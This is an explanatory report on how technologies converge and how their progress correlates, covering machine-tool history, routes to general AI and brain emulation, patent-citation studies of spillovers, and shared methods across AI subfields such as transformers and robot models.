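# Converging and correlated technological progress: how AI subfields and neuroscience may speed one another up

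## What it means for technologies to converge and for their progress to be correlated

Technologies converge when separate fields come to rely on the same methods, components or knowledge. Their progress is correlated when they advance faster or slower than their own trends at the same time. Convergence and correlation often occur together, but either can occur without the other, and the difference matters when using progress in one field to predict progress in another.

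Brain mapping is one example. To find out how the neurons in a piece of brain connect, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice through an electron microscope, and trace every cell from one image to the next. People can do this only very slowly. Software that grew out of artificial intelligence (AI) research on image recognition now does much of the tracing, which speeds up work on the connectome, the map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined how one might copy a human brain, with image-recognition software doing this tracing. AI researchers might also learn from a good map how brains compute and build better software as a result, but it is harder to tell whether that will happen.

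### Telling the links apart

The tracing software is an example of a spillover, in which progress in one field (here, AI) causes progress in another (neuroscience). It is also a small example of convergence, because brain-mapping laboratories and AI laboratories now use the same kind of image-recognition program. Both fields also benefit from cheaper computing, which is a common cause, meaning a shared input that moves several fields at once. If the price of computing falls faster than expected, AI and brain mapping may both advance faster than their past trends in the same years. Their progress would then be correlated, but the timing alone would not show how much of it came from software passing between the fields and how much from cheaper computing.

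Technologies can converge without their progress being correlated. In the 1870s some factories made sewing machines and bicycles with much the same tools, yet the two products did not improve in step. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, quotes a British observer who thought that some sewing machines of 1855 were already so good that they had hardly been improved on by 1867. By contrast, some early bicycles reportedly weighed over a hundred pounds, and most of their development was still to come.

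Rosenberg also describes a spillover that did not depend on convergence. Until about 1840, moving heavy machinery around the United States was so expensive that each maker built many kinds of machine for nearby customers. Railways lowered freight costs, which let makers specialize in a few kinds and sell them across the country. This would have happened even if railway engineers and machine builders had shared no methods. A spillover can also take decades to arrive, in which case the two fields may never progress quickly in the same year.

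Progress can also be correlated without either of these. Suppose a government doubles its science budget, and astronomy and soil chemistry both beat their trends over the next five years. Neither field has borrowed anything from the other, but the budget is a common cause. A common cause does not always produce correlated progress. If the budget had grown by the same percentage every year for decades, that growth would already be part of each field's trend, and neither field would depart from it. Two fields can also beat their trends in the same year by coincidence.

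Technology coupling, Bostrom's term from *Superintelligence* (2014), is a link between two technologies so strong that developing one tends to lead to the other. One may be a necessary step towards the other, or the other may be an obvious next use of the same work. For example, a country that builds a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit has done most of the work of building a long-range missile. Because the same work yields both, the two technologies did not start out separate and converge, and no discovery had to pass from one field to another. Most couplings probably do involve spillovers, but a coupling is a stronger link than a spillover alone. Rosenberg cites an account of turret lathes that were developed to make bicycle wheel hubs and later used to make locomotive crankpins. This was a spillover but not a coupling, because making bicycles does not tend to lead to locomotives.

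### How the idea developed

*Exploring the research landscape of convergence from a TIM perspective* (Sick and Bröring, 2022), a review of 120 articles on innovation management, credits Rosenberg with first using the concept of convergence in that field. He applied it to industries that sold unrelated products but made them with the same processes.

In Hartford, Connecticut, for example, the historian Eric Hintz describes how Samuel Colt's armoury made revolvers from interchangeable parts, using specialised lathes, drill presses and milling machines, with gauges to check each piece. Mechanics who had learned these methods at Colt's often left to join other firms or start their own, and found that milling a revolver's trigger was similar to milling a sewing machine's bobbin. One of them, George Fairfield, came to run the Weed Sewing Machine Company. In 1878, when sewing-machine sales were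 slumping, he agreed to make fifty bicycles for the businessman Albert Pope. In England, Rosenberg notes, the Coventry Sewing Machine Company had also moved into bicycles in the late 1860s. By 1905 the US census office was reporting that many bicycle plants had turned to making automobiles.

This history is good evidence that techniques spread, largely through people who changed jobs. It is much weaker evidence about how much this sped up progress. Nobody knows how much later cheap bicycles would have come to Hartford without Colt's armoury, and there is no similar city without the armoury to compare it with.

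Rosenberg also emphasizes the machine-tool makers, who supplied all these industries. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to the next. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies the same idea to information and communications technology, and stresses the pool of knowledge that builds up in a competitive supplying industry. So a supplier can be a common cause of progress, when its improvements reach many customers at once, and can also pass one customer's progress on to others.

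The word "convergence" has become harder to use since the 1980s. Sick and Bröring found that different authors call the same process technology convergence, technology fusion or two-way technology convergence. Most of the literature assumes an idealised sequence in which scientific disciplines begin to cite one another and collaborate, then their technologies overlap, then their markets combine, and finally a new industry segment appears. The links between AI and neuroscience belong mainly to the first two steps.

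In 2002, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge gave convergence a more ambitious meaning in a US report they edited, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. The report urged governments and researchers to combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Rosenberg had studied what industries had already done, whereas Roco and Bainbridge described what these four fields might do if encouraged. Roco (2024) still presents convergence as a core strategy for scientific progress, and the US National Science Foundation runs a funding scheme with the word in its name. This shows that funders want fields to combine, but it gives a forecaster only weak evidence that progress in one field has sped up another.

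In 2014, Bostrom instead asked which technology would arrive first, and whether people who pushed for one might get another. His main example is that an attempt to copy the brain may produce an AI that merely resembles it (summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group).

### Three routes to general AI

General AI is AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, considers three routes to it:

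- De novo AI is AI that people design and train without copying the brain. Today's language models count as this.
- Brain-like AI borrows the brain's algorithms without copying any one brain.
- Whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. In Eth's version, researchers scan the brain of a particular person, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer.

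Bostrom's 2014 article used slightly different categories. He distinguished a mathematical route, which works from first principles, from a brute-force route, which might use enormous computing power to breed programs by trial and selection. This report counts both as de novo AI.

The lines between de novo AI, brain-like AI and emulation are not sharp. Bostrom thought researchers already knew that the brain is a neural network and that it learns by reinforcement, that is, from reward and penalty. AI engineers use both ideas, and a language model is itself an artificial neural network. It counts as de novo AI because its designers were not trying to reproduce how a brain works, but a stricter reader could object. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-like AI and emulation. Where a forecaster draws these lines affects how much neuroscience seems to have contributed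 to AI, so they should define the categories before estimating that contribution.

### What a brain model has to reproduce

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. A synapse is the place where one neuron passes a signal to another. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical that the receiving cell detects. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its output fibre when its inputs push it past a threshold.

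Eth lists features of the brain that are missing from scientists' earlier picture of it as simple nodes sending spikes across passive synapses. Neurons come in many types, and they compute within their cell bodies and branches. Some 200 less common signalling chemicals work alongside about ten common ones. Neurons also influence one another through local electric fields, without any synapse, and the supporting glial cells affect transmission too. A model of the brain could leave out some of this and still work, but nobody yet knows how much.

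In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say that a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them. For example, a program simulates a pocket calculator if it prints the right answers to sums, and emulates it if it also reproduces the calculator's memory and processing steps. The emulation can ignore the electronics underneath because memory and processing steps are the chosen level of detail.

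They also give a formal version. Let a system have a state x, which changes by a rule f, and an output O, which depends on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)), where I is the input.

A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs when started from nearly the same state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one matching between the two systems' states.

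Taken strictly, this definition probably rules out brains. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser test, which a model may pass if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, because it would then do something the original might have done.

Their proposal also rests on the hypothesis that one can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. One would need a database of its parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. In principle, researchers could know everything about how the cortex is organised without knowing why it is organised that way or where intelligence comes from. A partial brain emulation is a model that captures some working part or principle of a brain but not the whole.

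The word "neuromorphic" causes confusion because people apply it to both algorithms and hardware. Bostrom and Eth use "neuromorphic AI" for what this report calls brain-like AI, which concerns algorithms. Neuromorphic hardware means chips based on features of nervous tissue, such as spikes and memory placed beside computation. Progress in one is not by itself progress in the other, because a programmer can run an algorithm taken from the brain on ordinary processors, and a company can build a spiking chip and use it for a task unrelated to general AI.

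### What each route needs

For each route, Eth works backwards to the technologies that would make it possible and draws the result as a diagram. The diagram's main content fits in a table.

| Prerequisite | De novo AI | Brain-like AI | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Needed | Needed | Needed, presumably in larger amounts |
| AI research | Needed | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
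| Neuroscience | Not listed as a main requirement | Needed, mostly for concepts | Needed, mostly for detail |
| Nanoscale neural probes | Not listed as a main requirement | Useful | Probably needed |

The probes are the most disputed entry. They would be small enough to record activity inside parts of many living neurons at once, but nobody had developed them when Eth wrote. Eth argues that electron microscopy shows structure but cannot show activity because it destroys the tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging leaves the brain intact, but its resolution is too low, and electrodes on single cells cover too few neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that many automated microscopes working in parallel, together with laboratory experiments on living neurons, might be enough. Eth doubts it, partly because neurons in a dish can behave differently from neurons in a brain. His case is reasonable, but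 it depends on how much subcellular detail an emulation must include, which remains an open question.

The prerequisites also help one another. Faster hardware lets AI researchers test algorithms more quickly, and better algorithms can find better chip designs. Nanotechnology could supply the probes, as well as new materials for chips as silicon reaches its limits. Hardware and AI research help both nanotechnology and neuroscience through computer modelling. Neuroscience would help engineers design the probes, which would then help neuroscience.

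Hardware is the obvious common cause because it is the only technology that all three routes need directly. But unexpectedly fast or slow progress in hardware may not change the date of every route, because that date depends on the bottleneck, the prerequisite that arrives last. For example, enough hardware for an emulation might arrive in ten years, the neuroscience in twenty and the probes in thirty. Getting the hardware five years early would then not make emulation arrive sooner, unless the extra computing also sped up work on the probes.

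Eth gives reasons for these links but doesn't measure them. His link from AI research to neuroscience would hold whether AI saved brain mappers a week or thirty years, but a forecaster needs to know how much time it would save. He also doesn't discuss how neuroscience might help de novo AI, the step that would complete the loop in the tracing software example.

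## How progress in one technology predicts progress in another

The arrows between technologies in Eth's diagram have no numbers on them. Adding a number requires comparing records of how two technologies improved, and the most obvious comparison gives the wrong answer.

### Why two rising lines are not evidence of a link

Suppose two unrelated technologies improve steadily, one by 20% a year and the other by 30%. After ten years, the first is about 6 times better than when it started and the second about 14 times. On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth is a straight line. The first line rises by ln(1.2), or about 0.18, each year, and the second by ln(1.3), or about 0.26. The second line is always about 1.44 times as high as the first, so the correlation between them is exactly 1, the highest possible value. The same would be true of any two technologies that improve at steady percentage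 rates, even if they were unrelated.

Real technologies have good years and bad years. In the table below, each technology gains 0.05 more than usual in a good year and 0.05 less in a bad one. Years 1 and 2 are good for technology A, and years 1 and 3 are good for technology B.

| Year | A's gain | A's total | B's gain | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
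| 2 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 1.04 |

The totals still have a correlation of 0.99, but the yearly gains have a correlation of zero, because B had large gains in one of A's good years and one of its bad years. Zero is correct, since the two technologies have no link. Scores on AI tests can easily suggest a false link in the same way, because most of them rise from year to year.

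To find evidence that two technologies are linked, we have to check whether one beats its own trend when the other does, or some time afterwards. This check can miss a real link, because steady help from one field becomes part of the other's trend, as does the effect of a steadily growing science budget.

### How a single technology departs from its trend

Before looking for shared deviations, we need to know how technologies normally deviate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) generalised Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In their version, the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and the percentage differs between technologies. They gathered 66 cost series, from chemicals and food to computer hardware, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant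 improvement. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, solar panel costs by about 10% and US milk costs by about 2%.

Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for next year starts from the higher price and does not return to the old trend line. Two unrelated costs can therefore stay on the same side of their old trend lines for years by chance, which makes their distances from those lines look correlated. Comparing yearly changes, as in the table above, largely avoids this problem.

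To test the model, Farmer and Lafond pretended to stand at many dates in the past, estimated each trend from the last few years and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The model implies that the average squared error, measured against the technology's own yearly ups and downs, should be

(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from shocks that pile up, and the τ²/m term comes from having misjudged the trend. With five past changes, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for ten years ahead. Taking square roots, the typical error is five times as large.

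The real errors grew with time in about this way, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1), with θ = 0.63

In other words, good years tend to follow good years. When they call their model a "correlated geometric random walk", they mean only this correlation over time within one technology. The model contains no link between technologies. When they compared solar panels with a hypothetical rival, they assumed that the two costs moved independently. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on how to divide investment between technologies, includes a version in which two costs have correlated shocks, for instance because the same innovation lowers both. It tries three values for the correlation and then returns to independent shocks. Neither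 work estimates how strongly real technologies move together, which anyone making a joint forecast would need to know.

Such an estimate would be hard to get from cost records because many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly values. At that length, the correlation between two technologies' yearly changes would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant in a standard test, and higher still if good years come in runs. A real but modest link between transistors and solar panels could therefore go unnoticed. Researchers can use patents instead, because they cover hundreds of fields and record which earlier inventions each new one builds on.

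### Links in the patent record

If patents on coatings often cite earlier patents on chemicals, economists call chemicals "upstream" of coatings, because knowledge presumably flowed from one to the other. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million US patents, sorted into 36 broad fields and 484 narrower classes, to ask whether a boom upstream predicts a later boom downstream. From citations made before 1995 they worked out how heavily each field drew on every other field, and after how many years. They then predicted each field's patenting in 1995–2004:

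predicted patents in field j in year t = the sum, over every other field k and every age a from 1 to 10 years, of c(j,k,a) × P(k,t−a)

P(k,t−a) is the number of patents in field k in year t−a. The weight c(j,k,a) is the rate at which field j had cited field k's patents when they were a years old. By this formula, a field that used to cite electrical patents mostly when they were seven years old should produce more patents seven years after a boom in electrical patenting. Most of a field's citations are to its own earlier patents, but the main version leaves these out because they could predict the field's future patenting for many other reasons.

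For example, coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology had similar numbers of patents in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings drew a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemicals. Over the next decade, patenting grew much faster in the chemicals group than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

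Across all the broad fields, predicted patenting accounted for 55% of the variation in actual patenting. Much of this is another form of the statistical trap, since large fields tend to stay large and to sit near other large fields. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore removed each field's average and each year's average. Upstream patenting accounted for 14% of the remaining variation, which is the better figure to use and still substantial. A 10% rise in predicted patenting went with a rise of about 8.5% in actual patenting in the broad fields, but only 3–4% in the narrower classes. Nearly all the effect came from the ten upstream classes that a class cited most. A forecaster would therefore learn little from a general rise in invention, and more from progress in the few fields a technology draws on.

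Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, worked with growth rates, which are harder to predict than levels because they change so much from year to year. In their model, a field produces new knowledge from its own research effort R and from the stocks of knowledge K in all the fields it uses:

new knowledge in field i = θ_i × R_i^α × (the product over all fields j of K_j^(β·W_ij))

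W_ij is the share of field i's citations that go to field j, θ_i is the field's own productivity (unrelated to Farmer and Lafond's θ), α is the effect of research effort and β is the overall strength of the dependence on existing knowledge. If research effort in field i grows at a steady rate λ_i, the growth rates g eventually settle at

g_i = α·λ_i + β × (the sum over all fields j of W_ij·g_j)

So a field's growth comes partly from its own effort and partly from the average growth of the fields it cites, itself included.

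Pichler and colleagues give an example with two fields that each direct half their citations to the other, with α and β both 0.5. If research effort grows at 2% a year in the first field and 5% in the second, knowledge grows at 2.75% and 4.25%. If effort in the first field instead grows at 4%, knowledge grows at 4.25% in the first field and 4.75% in the second. The second field's growth rises by half a percentage point although its own research effort still grows at 5%, and it would not have risen if the two fields did not cite each other.

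The data were almost ten million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017, in about 650 fields, with about 90 million citations. The estimates of β were 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten years. Both are high, because growth in the model would reinforce itself without limit if β were above 1.

A good fit to the past can be misleading, so Pichler and colleagues also estimated the model on data from 1947 to 2002 and used it to predict patenting in each year from 2003 to 2017. The competing forecasts came from standard time-series models that use only a field's own history, a family that includes the simple random walk described above. There were two versions of the test:

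- In the first, the network model received the actual later growth of each field's neighbours. Its percentage error was smaller than that of the competing models by 28 points on average, and it did better in 86% of fields. The gain was about 3 points in the first year and peaked at about 63 in 2009.
- In the second, it received nothing from after 2002. The average gain was about 20 points, and it did better in 63% of fields. It was significantly better in 41% of them and significantly worse in 18%.

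These gains are differences between two percentage errors, so a gain of 28 points could mean cutting an error from 80% to 52%, which is a 35% reduction. Only the second version is a forecast that someone could have made in 2002. Even in that version, some of the gain might come from averaging, because an estimate that pools a field with its neighbours is steadier than one based on the field's own noisy record.

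Some groups of fields also contribute to one another's progress. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, looked for sets in which every field draws on at least one other field in the same set, so that progress can in principle go round in a loop. At the start of their data, fields in such sets had about twice as many patents on average as other fields, and by 2011 they had about ten times as many. A self-reinforcing loop would produce this pattern, but large fields also attract more citations, which makes them more likely to end up in a loop. Their size may therefore be as much a cause of their membership as a result of it.

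### Spillover or common cause?

Cheaper computing could lead both chip designers and drug designers to file more patents. If drug patents also happened to cite chip patents, the record would look much as it would if drug designers had learned from chip designs. This problem affects every result in the patent studies, and the three main studies deal with it in different ways.

The easiest common causes to remove are those that affect all fields equally, such as a year in which the patent office grants more patents of every kind. Acemoglu and colleagues remove them by subtracting each year's average. Pichler and colleagues' main equation has a separate constant for each field but not for each year, so a general surge could have inflated their β. They also compared fields within the same period, a comparison that a general surge cannot affect, and found that fields that cite fast-growing fields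 grew faster than other fields did. When they rewired the citation links at random 1,000 times, the relationship disappeared.

So it matters which fields cite which. But random rewiring also breaks up groups of fields that share an input. Chips, software and telecommunications, for example, cite one another heavily and all benefit from cheaper computing, and the rewiring test cannot show which of these makes them grow together. The forecasts that used the neighbours' later growth have the same limitation, because a shock that reached a field and its neighbours together would improve those forecasts even if no knowledge had passed between them.

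Acemoglu and colleagues ran a better test. Because citations between fields often run mainly one way, they could compare the fields that a given field cites (upstream) with the fields that cite it (downstream). If neighbouring fields were only sharing in the same boom, or if demand from users were driving a field's progress, downstream fields should predict its patenting too. In fact, most of the predictive power came from upstream fields. The researchers also used only upstream patents that came at least a year earlier. This is reasonable evidence for spillovers, but a common cause can also affect fields at different times. Cheaper transistors might help computer makers first and medical-device makers five years later, which would make it look as if progress in computers had spurred progress in medical devices.

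In a robustness check especially relevant to AI, Acemoglu and colleagues found that their results hold when any single field is left out, but depend on keeping at least some of the computer and communication fields. Computing may have been the main source of spillovers in those decades or the main common cause, and the check doesn't distinguish between the two. They cautiously describe their findings as "consistent with the idea" that upstream invention leads to more invention downstream.

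Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, come closest to measuring how much of the association is due to common causes. They analysed the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021, and measured how close 128 sectors were to one another, first by whether their abstracts used similar distinctive words and then by citations. In their baseline estimate, a 1% rise in patenting among sectors with similar wording was associated with a long-run rise of 0.54% in a sector's own patenting. For sectors linked by citations, the figure was 0.11%.

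They then added the yearly averages of all the variables across sectors and let each sector respond to those averages differently. This allows for a shock that reaches every sector but helps some more than others, as cheaper computing might. The estimates fell to 0.22% for wording and 0.03% for citations. On this evidence, more than half of the original association was movement shared across sectors. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues emphasise that the rest remained statistically significant. In a separate check on the baseline estimate, they replaced the real similarities in wording with random numbers, and the figure for wording went from 0.54% to −0.12%. The corrected estimates could still be too high, because a shock confined to a few neighbouring sectors barely changes the average of all 128, so the method doesn't remove its effect. They could also be too low, because if one technology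 does help every sector, its spillovers raise the averages and the method removes them along with the common causes.

They also looked at what happened to a sector after the year in which its neighbours had their largest jump in patenting. Over the whole period, the sector's own patenting showed no systematic response, but from 1995 onwards it rose within five years. Only 4 of the 128 sectors had the jump in the same year, so a single event affecting all sectors at once is unlikely to explain the rise. However, no clear response followed when they defined the jump by citations instead of wording, which makes it hard to put much weight on the result.

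None of these studies examines a field that sped up for reasons unrelated to its neighbours, which is the evidence needed to settle the question. Until someone finds many such cases, the fair reading is that spillovers between neighbouring technologies probably exist but are smaller than the headline figures suggest.

### What patents leave out

The patent studies measure links between technologies, but a patent is a legal claim to an invention and doesn't show how well the invention works or how much it lowers costs. A 10% rise in AI patents could accompany a large advance in what AI systems can do, or hardly any. Farmer and Lafond did measure costs, but they assumed that technologies improve independently. Pichler and colleagues list the connection between activity in the patent network and falling costs as a subject for future research.

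Patent counts in different fields can also rise together because the law changed. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues describe how US court decisions since 1980 extended patents to software, business methods and genetically engineered bacteria, and how looser standards encouraged applications for weaker inventions. Patenting in software and biotechnology could therefore have risen in the same years without either field advancing faster. Citations are imperfect evidence too, because companies sometimes hide the earlier work they relied on or cite strategically to block competitors, and citation habits differ between fields and between patent examiners.

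Each study addresses some of the limits of patent data. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues give more weight to patents that later ones cite often. They also compare the wording of patents, because wording depends less on how people choose to cite, but similar wording doesn't show which sector learned from which. Acemoglu and colleagues repeated their analysis with other patent classifications and got similar results, as did Pichler and colleagues. Changing the classification doesn't account for inventions that nobody patents.

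That last problem is the most serious one for AI and neuroscience, because AI researchers share many of their ideas through papers and published code, and neuroscientists share theirs mainly through papers and data. Patent classes also fit neuroscience badly. A new way of recording brain activity would probably fall into the class for "diagnosis, surgery and identification", which Pichler and colleagues found to have the largest spillovers to other fields of any class. A strong link from that class to computing would be evidence that medical technology matters to computing, but only weak evidence about neuroscience in particular. Patent data also lag behind research. Acemoglu and colleagues ended their data five years early so that the patent office could finish its reviews, and five years is a long time in AI. Farmer and Lafond's cost records include transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing,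 but nothing on AI systems or on mapping neurons.

Some recent work tries to include the science behind the patents. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study in economic history, separates knowledge of how nature works, such as astronomy and chemistry, from knowledge of how to do things, such as navigation and instrument-making. It estimates the spillovers in each direction, field by field. A study of AI and neuroscience would need the same design, because neuroscience may help AI much more or much less than AI helps neuroscience.

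*The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) found that scientific papers written jointly by researchers in different Chinese regions increased AI patenting across 26 regions between 2006 and 2020. Almost all of the gain went to regions where private companies did most of the research and development. The study covered spillovers between places within one field, so it provides little evidence about links between AI and other technologies. But it shows that the value of outside knowledge can depend heavily on who receives it, so an average across hundreds of patent classes may not apply to AI and neuroscience.

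## How advances spread between the subfields of AI

Researchers divide AI into subfields by the problem to be solved. Computer vision deals with images, speech recognition with sound, machine translation with text and robotics with movement. Until about 2012, people in these subfields mostly used different methods, many designed by hand for a single task. Today they often use the same chips, the same kind of neural network and sometimes the same trained model. Little of this sharing appears in patents, so the evidence has to come from how engineers built the systems and how well the systems score on tests.

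### Shared chips, money and data

Chip makers designed graphics chips for video games, to work out the colours of millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple multiplications that can run at the same time. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. By 2009 researchers at the University of Toronto were using such chips to train networks to recognise the sounds of speech. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, also at Toronto, used two gaming cards to train a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took about six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, where a program had five guesses for each photograph, their entry missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

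Graphics chips were a common cause of progress in speech recognition and computer vision, since both fields could have gained from them without learning anything from each other. But Hinton's group worked on both problems, so there was probably some spillover between the fields too.

Money and data can work in the same way. A company that trains one model to write, program and interpret images pays for progress in all three out of one budget. Developers use captioned pictures from the web to help train both programs that recognise images and programs that generate them. Shared inputs can also hold a subfield back, since a company that uses its chips to train a larger language model can't use them for a robot at the same time.

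### Shared architecture

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network built for translation. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer takes in the whole sentence at once and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give every other word. In "the bank of the river", for example, it can give "river" a large weight when it interprets "bank". Processing all the words in parallel also makes good use of graphics chips.

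Researchers in other subfields could use the transformer once they had turned their data into sequences. Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Speech-Transformer*, fed it short slices of sound instead of words. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated the squares as words. Their transformer did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size, the type Krizhevsky used, when trained on 1.3 million photographs, but it did as well or better when trained on 300 million. In 2022 a Google team applied the transformer to robot control with RT-1, which turned camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It learned from about 130,000 demonstrations that the team recorded on 13 robots over 17 months.

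This is convergence in the strict sense, so engineers who make transformers run faster help several subfields at once. It is harder to say how much the transformer sped up progress in vision. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu and colleagues (2022) updated a convolutional network with training methods and design details from vision transformers, and the updated network matched the transformers on standard image tests. Vision researchers clearly learned from the transformer, but they might have reached similar accuracy without switching to it.

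### One system inside another

Engineers can also build a trained model from one subfield into a system in another. This has become common in robotics. *WLA³* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes how developers adapt a vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text, into a policy, the program that chooses a robot's next movement.

An early example was RT-2, from Brohan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind. They started with a vision-language model trained on material from the web, and wrote each arm movement as a short string of numbers so that the model could produce movements the way it produces words. They then trained it further on a mixture of web material and the RT-1 demonstrations. In situations the demonstrations had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1.

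This is unusually direct evidence of a spillover, because both systems learned from the same robot demonstrations. However, RT-2 was also a much larger network. To check whether size explained the gain, Brohan and colleagues trained a large network of the same design on the robot data alone. It did very poorly, so size alone didn't help. But this check probably overstates the value of the web material, since such a large network is hard to train on so few demonstrations. RT-1, which Google designed for that amount of data, is the fairer comparison.

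Google DeepMind has since repeated the method with newer models. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) announced a robot model built on Gemini 2.0, the company's general model for text, images, audio and video. The latest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026. It uses one model to plan the robot's actions from the instructions and camera video, and another to generate its movement commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

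Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, helped with the training. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from a scene recorded by real cameras and helped researchers work out from video why a robot had failed. Progress in language models can therefore benefit robotics through the robot's own software and through the tools researchers use to develop it.

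DeepMind says that the new version succeeds 30–100% more often than the previous one, depending on the task. This doesn't measure the contribution of the language models, because DeepMind also made other changes, such as using 5,000 hours of data on handling objects to give several kinds of robot a shared sense of touch. *LA4VLA* (2026) found that robot policies improved when they first trained on instructions paired with movements, without any pictures. This suggests that robots need to learn how words relate to movements, which vision-language models leave out.

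### Similar internal representations

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Inputs that the network treats as alike get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the representations in different networks are becoming more alike. As vision and language models get larger, things with similar representations in one kind of model increasingly have similar representations in the other, even though one kind was trained on pictures and the other on text. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

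In one test, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of matching pictures and captions in the two lists. Better language models generally scored higher, but the best reached only about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,000 pictures, two random lists of ten would overlap by about 0.01 on average, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from full agreement. They leave open whether it counts as strong.

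Critics doubt that the similarity scores mean what they appear to. A larger network has more layers and longer lists of numbers, so it is more likely to match another network by chance. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations disappears, but the networks still tend to agree on which items are close neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that two networks could match without either representing reality. It recommends studying how a network uses its representations to carry out a task.

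Shared architecture may explain some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On a standard similarity measure, networks scored 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its similarity to other networks must come from their design. Trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning tended to fail.

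*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but accepts that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging towards. The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that different networks agree on which items are close neighbours. This agreement could make it easier to connect a vision model to a language model, because engineers would need only a simple translation between the two models' representations. But we can't tell from a similarity score how much time this saves, or whether progress in one subfield has sped up the other.

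### How researchers reduce many test scores to one number

If advances spread easily between subfields, a model that does well on one benchmark, or standard test, should usually do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general factor, g, explained this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to the correlations between abilities, and not simply to how many abilities someone has. AI researchers look for a similar factor by treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark as an exam.

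Suppose that many models take three tests, and that the scores on any two of the tests have a correlation of 0.8. We first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance, a measure of spread, of 1. The total variance is then 3. Next we add each model's three scores and divide by √3, which stops the sum from having a larger variance merely because it contains three scores. The variance of the result is

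(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

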